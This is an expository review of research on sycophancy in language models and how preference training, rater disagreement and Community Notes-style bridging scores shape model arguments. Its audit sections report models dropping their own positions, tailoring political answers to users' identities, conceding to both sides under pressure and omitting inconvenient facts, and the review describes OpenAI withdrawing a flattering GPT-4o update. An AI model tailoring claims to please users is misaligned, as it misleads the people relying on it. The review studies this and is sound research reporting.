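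The program that checked quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates may matter as much as the opponent. It marked genuine quotations, so invented ones like those that fooled the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have been left unmarked. The check doesn't catch genuine quotations taken out of context, so the opponent still has to point those out. It also doesn't stop a debater from choosing arguments to suit the judge's beliefs.

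A debate about Draft A would therefore need someone to argue that local drivers will pay most of the charge. It would also need city records that both sides could quote and a program could check. Ordinary preference data contain two competing answers, but neither replies to the other, so a rater who picks Draft A may never learn that anyone disputes its claim about commuters.

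## Audits of released models: whether arguments follow the user's beliefs

In most debate experiments, researchers tell each model which side to take. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, described the judge to the models and then let them choose a side. A model could defend the position it took when no judge was present, or the one the judge would probably like.

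To find out what each model said without an audience, Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were disputed questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and counted a model's most common answer as its prior position. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that led a model to change its answer, which left 145. This shows only that a model answers consistently, and they acknowledge that it is a fairly weak test of belief.

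For each remaining question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one example, the model had put duty ahead of retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their prior position for the judge's. They rarely switched without a description of the judge, so the description caused most of the switching. Claude and Gemini switched more when arguing alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more when facing an opponent.

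Switching was sensible because the models were instructed to convince the judge. The official in the congestion case gives a model the same kind of information by naming shopkeepers as the audience, but the official has already fixed the conclusion, so the model can adapt only its premises.

Carro and colleagues also had the models argue both sides of each question in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their prior position. The researchers take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, but Haiku may simply have agreed with the debaters. It had instructions to be objective instead of playing the vindictive character, and in repeated debates on a question it picked the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Many of the questions also had an answer that most models would share, such as whether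 a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Suppose Haiku shared the debater's position on nine questions in ten, and chose the side it already favoured 80% of the time regardless of the arguments. The debater's preferred side would then win

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of the debates, even if its arguments for both sides were equally good.

The quality ratings favored the opposite side. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its prior position, and more often chose the argument against as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this finding about people applies to AI. An unpopular position may also need more explaining. A developer who trained a model on GPT-5's comparisons would have rewarded the arguments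 that Haiku found less convincing. No people judged the debates or the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show which AI judge is closer to a human audience.

### The user's identity and the user's opinion

Researchers usually measure a model's politics with questionnaires written for people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tests six models on three of these questionnaires, which have 1,627 items in total. It kept the questions the same and varied only the identity of the person asking. Telling the models that the asker was a conservative Republican produced a large shift in their answers, so a model's political score depends partly on who appears to be asking.

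*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of a user's political identity and opinions, which usually go together. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for the left and for the right. One item reported that stricter air quality standards had raised investment in new renewable energy projects by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups defined by the Pew Research Center. Others contained a paragraph of opinion with no clue to the writer's identity, and some combined a group description with an opinion. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

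Users' stated opinions and identities both shifted the models' responses, but models that were more sensitive to one tended to be less sensitive to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments were 10.3 points further right after a right-wing opinion than after a left-wing one, while the gap between its most rightward and most leftward responses to an identity was only 4.6 points. For Kimi K2.5, the identity gap was 15.8 points and the opinion gap was −5.2, meaning that its comments moved away from the user's stated opinion. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed most of Kimi K2.5's sensitivity to its users.

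When a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, their effects were not additive. The average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. The results were most striking when identity and opinion conflicted. When a user from the group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both moved almost seven points to the right, following the view such a person would typically hold even though the user had just written the opposite.

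The response to identity wasn't symmetrical either. Six models moved less far to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most right-wing group, than for Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues noticed that these models tended to write about the more right-wing group as a subject for analysis.

The sizes of these shifts are less certain than their direction. The model was told that it was writing an analysis for a user with the background described, which is close to asking it to tailor the analysis. The AI judges also agreed less with one another when prompts combined identity and opinion, and on 100 of those comments their average score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

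Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models short biographies that combined a political ideology with race, gender, age and education, for 2,700 different users. Eight models then answered survey questions about contentious issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia on a five-point scale. All eight gave more liberal answers to liberals and more conservative answers to conservatives:

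| Model | Difference between answers to liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 |
| Command A | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 |

Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Fu and colleagues found large identity effects, but their nine groups are political types, and a label like "Committed Conservatives" more or less states the user's politics. Both audits suggest that models respond mainly to political information and much less to demographic information that only hints at it.

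Two other tests in the same study changed the question instead of the user. In one, the researchers swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". With the terms swapped, open-weight models supported the opposite side in 16.9% of matched pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. In the other, the researchers built a political assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Answers to questions with opposing assumptions differed by 1.14 points on average. Some of that difference reflects agreement with the assumptions themselves, because the multiple-choice versions asked models to rate two different statements.

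These two tests also had lopsided results. Wording that favoured one designated side, generally the side models took with liberal users, moved answers 0.74 points from the neutral survey questions, while wording that favoured the opposite side moved them only 0.23 points. The models may have started with less room to move in one direction, but the design can't confirm this. Refusals were also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts and failed to answer more often when the user was conservative, so the biography results exclude it.

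### Models under sustained argument

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The 38 topics ranged from abortion and pension reform to whether the Earth is round. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, who kept pressing the assistant for an opinion in half of the conversations and argued about the topic without ever asking for one in the other half.

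The simulated user supported the claim in one conversation, opposed it in another and was undecided in a third. Another AI model read each transcript and classified the assistant's last reply as endorsing the claim, rejecting it, staying balanced or refusing to engage. Nogueira and colleagues counted a topic as sycophantic if the assistant ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

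| Model | Sycophantic topics when asked for an opinion | Sycophantic topics when the user argued |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |

The median across all 13 models rose from 50.0% to 78.9%, or about 1.6 times. This is smaller than the two to three times in the paper's abstract, though a few models changed by that much or more. The paper comes largely from Maritaca AI, which had two of its own models in the test. One of them, Sabiá-4, sided with both users on 92.1% of topics under argument, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour the firm's products.

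It is debatable how many of these concessions were mistakes. When the user was arguing, the judge checked whether the assistant had conceded the user's points, and someone who has just heard five rounds of good arguments for pension reform might reasonably concede several. But an assistant that agrees with both a supporter and an opponent of the reform has told at least one of them something it wouldn't defend in front of the other. On scientific questions, the concessions were clearly mistakes: some models defended vaccines, climate science and evolution when asked for their view, but gave way when the user argued against them.

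### Different conclusions and different premises

A model can change its argument to suit the user's beliefs without changing its conclusion. Suppose two officials ask for an argument in favour of the congestion charge, and one mentions being conservative and the other liberal. The model might tell the conservative that commuters will pay nearly all of the charge and the liberal that wealthy residents will. Both answers support the charge, so they would get the same score for stance.

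Most of these audits would not detect whether a model picks premises to suit the user's beliefs. Carro and colleagues recorded which side a model chose, whether it won and how good its arguments seemed, but not whether it picked premises to suit the judge. The biography test used multiple-choice answers, which contain no premises, and the political questionnaires have the same limitation. Nogueira and colleagues classified only the assistant's final position.

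Fu and colleagues came closest to measuring premises. Their judges flagged comments that left out one side's facts while presenting the other's:

| Information about the user | Comments that left out one side's facts |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Identity only | 20% |
| Opinion only | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 39% |

Every news item contained evidence for both sides, so a flagged comment had used only some of the facts the model was given. Draft C has the same fault, since it reported the rise in shop takings but not the equal rise elsewhere. Models made fewer omissions when they were given only the user's identity than when they were given an opinion, even though identity alone greatly changed some models' conclusions. Fu and colleagues warn that this kind of bias is harder to notice. The researchers didn't check whether models invented facts to suit their users, so the flag doesn't cover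 false premises.

Another audit, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), examined persuasive techniques in ordinary conversation. It simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using 40 Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. Some of the models were told to be persuasive, and the rest had almost no instructions. Without being asked to persuade anyone, the models used at least one technique from a list of 40 in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

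The near-perfect rate is less alarming given that the list includes logical reasons and encouragement, since any helpful answer is likely to offer one or the other. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones, while people relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. The topic made a considerable difference, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The researchers also varied the user's way of responding across 15 styles, from venting to arguing, but this made little difference.

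Poungpeth and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind or whether the reasons in them were true. But their result suggests that a model that favours certain premises would express them often, including to people who never asked for an argument.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Audits use invented users, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on real users' reactions. The updated model was so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

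OpenAI later published a longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*. The update had included several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that each change might have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

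According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers found the model slightly "off" before the launch, but a trial with users went well and OpenAI released it. The trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, their approval can train a model to agree and also lead its developer to believe the training worked.

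Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, as is usually the case with thumbs-up ratings. The GPT-4o episode fits their conjecture but isn't a good test of it, because several changes happened at once. Memory alone could have increased agreement, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that finished models agree more when they have a profile of the user.

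Experiments with people suggest why this kind of feedback is risky. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or something illegal. For example, if people affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would affirm about 60%. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship, but they still trusted and preferred the AI that affirmed them.

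Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, showed no preference for more sycophantic advice. The subject may explain the difference, since people describing a quarrel may want to hear that they were right, while people making a decision are worse off if the advice is bad. An official who has to defend a congestion charge in public is probably more like someone making a decision, at least if they expect somebody to check the figures. Cheng and colleagues studied approval of people's conduct, so their results are weak evidence of which factual premises users would reward in an argument about policy.

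### What developers ask of a model that argues

OpenAI describes user feedback as a way to teach models to apply the principles in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks its models to keep the factual content of an answer to an objective question the same however the user phrases the question, not to change their stance just to agree, and not to steer users toward an agenda of their own. Studies by Fu and colleagues and by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found behaviour that seems to conflict with the spirit of these rules, though most of their questions were matters of opinion and only some of the models they tested came from OpenAI.

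Anthropic deals more directly with requested arguments in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which don't include persuasive essays that a user has asked for. Claude may therefore write Draft A without lying to the official, who knows what the request was. The shopkeepers don't know about the request, so an objection to the draft would have to rest on Anthropic's rules about harm to other people. When Claude speaks for itself, Anthropic wants it to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound reasoning.

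The constitution also says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognise. Draft A in the congestion case is written for a different audience. It is meant to please the people the official hopes to win over, and a supporter of the charge who had read the city's records might be embarrassed by it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political perspectives, such as a pair asking the model to argue for each of two parties' policies. An AI grader compares the depth and quality of the two answers and records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants.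 Its grader checks for five faults, including one-sided coverage and escalation of the user's language.

These tests would catch a model that argues well for one party and grudgingly for the other, but they don't measure whether the premises are true. A model could do well on Anthropic's test by giving each side an equally polished argument from an equally doubtful premise, provided the grader didn't recognise the premises as false.

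### Why these audits can't isolate preference training

Suppose an audit finds that a model's answers to liberals and conservatives differ by 1.2 points. The difference may already have been 1.1 points after pre-training, because text written for liberals mostly contains liberal views, or it may have been only 0.2 points, with preference training adding the rest. The finished model would give the same answers in both cases. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their study can't identify the cause, and that finding it would require testing the same model after successive stages of training, as Yang and colleagues did for agreement with users.

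Comparing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because the models differ in size, pre-training text, fine-tuning data and raters, and outsiders know little about most of these. Poungpeth and colleagues argue that differences between developers show that training shapes a model's persuasive habits, and Nogueira and colleagues say that training made Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resistant to argument. Both claims are plausible, but the comparisons can't separate the effects of training from those of the other differences.

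Like the common tests of sycophancy, these audits would miss a slant that raters had taught a model to give every user. Fu and colleagues subtracted each model's score without information about the user from its score with that information, which removes whatever the two scores have in common. A habit of blaming commuters would remain in the baseline answers, mixed with whatever the model had learned about commuters from the rest of its training.

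## Pooling raters who disagree

A model that blames commuters in every answer may have learned to do so from raters. But raters seldom agree about arguments, and some would have picked Draft B. Preference training combines all their choices into one score per answer, and how it combines them determines whose beliefs the model learns.

### How much raters differ

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people to choose the more persuasive argument in each of 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50 pairs. One language model had written all the arguments, and all of them supported a ban on single-use plastics. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time.

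Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for such chance agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the rate at which raters disagree, and $D_e$ is the rate expected if their choices were unrelated to what they were judging. Here $D_o$ is 0.44 and $D_e$ is about 0.50, so alpha is about 0.12 (the paper gives 0.118). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

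If raters had split 67 to 33 on every pair, agreement would also have been about 56%. The statistic doesn't show whether a third of the raters consistently wanted something different or everybody was unsure. Raters might also agree more often about arguments that differ more in quality than one model's attempts at the same topic do.

GPT-5-mini picked the majority's choice in 72.0% of the pairs, and Bamberger and colleagues conclude that its judgments match human ones well on this topic. But an AI rater that imitates the majority records only one choice per pair, which doesn't show how many people would have chosen differently.

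*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveys 103 datasets in which people judged arguments. For one set of 304 online debate arguments, it compares three groups of raters:

| Raters | Alpha for overall quality | Alpha for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.443 | 0.314 |
| Students new to the task | 0.233 | 0.208 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.140 | 0.107 |
| Experts and students together | 0.126 | 0.098 |

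Agreement was modest even among the experts, who had devised the quality criteria. Agreement across both groups combined, shown in the last row, was lower than among the experts or the students alone. If the students had applied the same standards as the experts but less carefully, the combined figure should have fallen between the two. The groups probably applied different standards or used the rating scale differently.

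According to the survey, disagreement can come from mistakes and unclear items as well as real differences in judgment, but it doesn't estimate the share of each. These causes call for different remedies. Suppose three raters pick Draft A, one by clicking the wrong button, one because it is shorter, and one because they believe commuters cause the jams. Collecting more labels will average out the wrong clicks, and clearer instructions may settle whether brevity should count, but neither will change the third rater's mind about commuters.

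Most datasets don't contain enough information to tell these raters apart. Only 24 of the 103 include individual judgments, and only five record the raters' stance on any topic. In three datasets, the developers excluded raters who disagreed with the others, treating dissent as error. One of the five with stances, UKPConvArg1, has 16,000 items and about 3,900 crowdworkers, so researchers could at least use it to test whether supporters and opponents of a position judge the same arguments differently.

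### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study how ordinary reward models learn from raters who differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a belief about commuters. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often, so it describes real training only approximately.

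Suppose argument A blames commuters and argument B relies on delivery times, as before. A new argument C (not the earlier draft about shop takings) starts from the city's traffic counts, which everyone trusts. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, C second and B last. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. Each group values its first choice at 1.0, C at 0.9 and its last choice at 0.

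| Argument | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 40% against A, 60% against B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 40% against A, 40% against C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

C is a close second choice for everyone and has the highest average value, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A first, at about 0.27, with C at 0 and B at −0.27. If a model writes each kind of argument a third of the time, best-of-8 sampling with these scores returns A 96% of the time.

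If both groups valued C at only 0.5, A would have the highest average value. Yet every rater would still rank the three arguments in the same order, so the comparisons would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover which answer has the highest average value. Their example is an advice service for students applying to college. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the service learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

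The three-argument example assumes that raters always notice a difference of 0.1. Suppose instead that they choose their favourite over C with probability $q$, but never get the large differences wrong. A's Borda score becomes $0.3(1 + q)$ and C's becomes $1 - 0.5q$, so A wins only if $q$ is above 0.875. When raters waver between close options, their choices therefore give the reward model some information about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when raters choose probabilistically in this way, Borda's loss of average value has an upper limit, which rises as their choices become more decisive. Raters who are certain about commuters may be decisive enough for A to win.

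Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins with seven pairwise victories to blue's six. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favouring consensus in this way could produce models that feel like "the safe average". But Borda count can also reject a compromise. An option that everybody ranks second out of three scores exactly 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however highly they value it, and that can be too low to win. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which a compromise with the highest total value loses.

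Raters can also gain by lying. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to B, C beats B every time and its Borda score rises to 0.7, ahead of A's 0.6. The minority then gets an argument it values at 0.9 instead of one it values at 0.

*Jackpot!* proposes a different voting rule, maximal lotteries, which respects majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a way of reweighting the Bradley-Terry training objective to similar effect. Either change would make blue win in the colour example, but C would still lose because 60% of raters prefer A to each alternative.

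### Ranges of scores and separate scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. Ideally, it would learn that answer A is worth 1.0 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, while answer C is worth about the same to everyone. A cautious developer could then choose C because it has the best low-end score.

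The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. From the learned ranges of scores, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed without labels. The drop correctly indicated that the mixed data lacked relevant information, in this case which standard the raters had used.

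Low-end scores also made the reward safer. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. With low-end scores from another version of the method, the rate was 13.4%. However, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

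Raters' differing beliefs about a disputed policy may be harder to detect than two distinct sets of instructions. In the three-argument example, the reward model has only three percentages to learn from, all 60%. These fit both the true account, in which A and B divide people and C doesn't, and a false one, in which everybody finds A middling while B and C divide people. Comparisons with many other arguments would help distinguish the two. But even a correct range of scores shows only that raters differ. If 40% of raters refuse to believe a premise, choosing arguments by their low-end scores would penalise that premise equally whether it is true or false.

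A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group, but would need to know which group each rater belongs to. Raters may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The survey of argument datasets adds that individual raters often judge too few items, that chance patterns can look like group differences, and that detailed personal information puts raters' privacy at risk.

Training a separate reward for each group would also encourage arguments from premises that the group already accepts. If the model gives A to the 60% and B to the 40%, everyone gets their first choice and the average value is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for C, but the commuter premise is no better supported than before. The official who needs one leaflet for all the shopkeepers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

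### How Community Notes credits agreement between camps

Bridging methods give credit to answers that people approve of despite usually disagreeing with each other. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where users attach short corrections or added context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm, which predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

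$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The first two terms describe how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The last term multiplies the rater's position by the note's position, so it is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system estimates these positions from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which is high only if people rate the note better than their own leanings would predict.

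For example, suppose one camp is at +1, the other is at −1, and the generosity terms add up to 0.4 for everyone. If the first camp rates argument A at 1 and the second rates it at 0, then $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.1$ fit the equation exactly. Argument B has the same helpfulness score, $i_n = 0.1$, but $f_n = -0.5$. Both camps rate argument C at 0.9 on average, which gives $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.5$. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the thresholds as 0.40 or more for a helpful note and −0.08 or less for an unhelpful one. C would therefore appear on the post and A wouldn't, even if A's camp were larger. The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero, which makes it harder for notes with few ratings to qualify as helpful.

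Before 28 February 2022, X counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters did. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the rule changed. Contributors' ratings split less cleanly into two opposing groups afterwards, although negative ratings became more common. Fewer notes reached a settled status under the new rule. Ten outside evaluators scored a sample of later notes higher on average than earlier ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other changes on the platform could have contributed to these results, and the estimated positions aren't direct measures of ideology.

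Bridging may select notes by their subject more than by their argument. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win approval from both sides, while notes on partisan topics don't. It also finds that 71.2% of notes lean toward their author's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using Community Notes to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. They warn that maximising this score alone would produce a bland, inoffensive style.

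### AI-written notes and the raters' ideology

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes, which X labelled as AI-written. The researchers compared 1,614 of these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. These are the estimated average ratings on the scale from 0 to 1:

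| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum, but right-leaning raters barely preferred them. Another of their statistical models treats ideology as a continuous scale, on which "right-leaning" starts at 0.15. Its estimates imply that raters to the right of about 0.55 preferred the human notes, though a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as people did, while people cited posts on X more. This might explain why right-leaning raters liked the AI notes less than others did, if they trust those outlets less, but Li and Bakker didn't test it.

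A smaller share of AI notes than human notes appeared on posts (13.07% compared with 18.02%). The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed wasn't significant. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest.

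Raters' labels give some idea of why they liked the AI notes. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% compared with 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% compared with 22.3%). They marked AI and human notes incorrect at similar rates (24.0% and 22.6%) among ratings that allowed such criticism. These labels are raters' opinions, and nobody independently checked the notes' accuracy.

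### Shared errors and divisive truths

A second camp's approval adds evidence that a note is true only to the extent that the two camps make different mistakes. Suppose half of all notes are true, and each camp approves 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A note that one camp approves is true 73% of the time. If the camps err independently, a note that both approve is true 88% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 73%.

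People who disagree about the congestion charge may still agree about who drives into the centre. Supporters might blame commuters because they want commuters to pay the charge, and opponents might blame them because they want a new car park outside the city instead. A note that blamed commuters could then get the same high helpfulness score as C.

An accurate note can also fail. If one camp rates it at 1 and the other at 0.2, the equation from the earlier example gives it a helpfulness score of only 0.2, half of what it needs. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displays around 10% of notes and that many accurate but politically sensitive ones never appear. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the developer of an AI note writer for the American midterm elections similarly found that accurate, neutrally worded corrections were not guaranteed to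 be published.

The need for broad approval also gives organised groups something close to a veto. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was soon rated helpful. The person who had made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its helpful rating after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but the magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

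*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites evidence that notes with helpful status tend to be accurate in some domains, but adds that bridging may neglect claims that are checkable and contentious. That evidence comes mostly from notes by people who weren't being trained to maximise the score. Eight AI bots now write half of the notes on X, according to a report listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, and Li and colleagues warn that a model optimised for helpfulness ratings could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. If both camps blame commuters, training on a bridging score would reward a model for blaming them too, and the developer would see no disagreement in the ratings that might signal a problem.

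## Measuring persuasiveness, agreement and truth separately

Ordinary preference data don't show whether Draft A argued well or merely suited a rater who already blamed commuters. To tell, a researcher also needs to know what each rater believed beforehand, whether the argument's claims are true, and what readers believed afterwards. A single study could collect all of this information.

### A crossed design

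For example, the claim might be that most of the cars in the city centre belong to commuters. The researchers ask each rater how probable the claim is before showing them any argument, because an argument may change their mind. They should preferably ask some days ahead, among unrelated questions, so that raters don't feel bound to defend an answer they have just given. The researchers then select similar numbers of believers and disbelievers. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* includes a pilot study that shows why it matters to select raters in a controlled way.

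Next, the researchers write arguments on both sides, some sound and some flawed. In this design, an argument is "sound" if its premises are true and make its conclusion more probable. This is looser than the strict sense, in which a sound argument's conclusion must be true, so opposite conclusions can both have sound arguments. For example, one argument might cite a count of number plates on the main roads at eight in the morning, when most cars come from outside the city. Another might cite a midday survey of parked cars, most of which belong to residents. To avoid being selective, each should mention the other's evidence and explain why it deserves less weight.

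Each flawed argument contains a deliberate fault, such as an invented figure or a conclusion that doesn't follow. All the arguments should be similar in length, tone and number of claims. Each kind needs several examples, since one badly worded argument could otherwise distort the result.

Both believers and disbelievers rate every argument, though no one person has to rate them all. It helps to ask about different qualities separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses data in which crowdworkers compared 1,271 arguments on 20 topics for their logic, rhetoric and "dialectical" quality, meaning how far they help to resolve a disagreement. But separate questions don't remove the influence of belief. Logical quality here includes whether the premises are worthy of acceptance, and dialectical quality includes whether the audience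 accepts the argument, so a rater who disbelieves a premise can properly mark an argument down on both.

Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so these data can't show how someone with the opposite belief would have chosen. AI raters would be a poor substitute for additional human judges. Of the 12 open models that Ocampo and colleagues tested, even the best agreed only moderately with the crowdworkers' choices (kappa = 0.493).

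Three other groups, who haven't seen the ratings, then check the arguments. Fact-checkers verify each claim, perhaps with help from a model that can search, as in the large persuasion experiments. A second group judges whether the conclusion follows, using versions that replace "commuters" with a group people don't blame for traffic, such as "bakers". A third group compares each argument with the full evidence and looks for omissions that would change a fair-minded reader's view.

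Finally, the researchers ask raters again how probable the claim is. If a rater has already read four arguments, the researchers can't tell which one changed their mind, so they should ask right after the first argument and collect the remaining ratings later. A control group answers both questions without reading an argument on the topic. The researchers should compare believers and disbelievers separately, because someone who starts at 90% can rise only ten points.

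### Estimating the effect of agreement

A simple model of the ratings is

$$R_{ij} = q_j + l_i + \lambda a_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives argument $j$. It depends on the argument's quality $q_j$, the rater's general leniency $l_i$, the rater's prior agreement with the conclusion $a_{ij}$, and an error $e_{ij}$ that covers everything else. Agreement is +1 if the rater already believed the conclusion and −1 if the rater disbelieved it. The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much agreement affects ratings. If a believer and a disbeliever are equally lenient, their ratings of the same argument will differ by $2\lambda$ on average.

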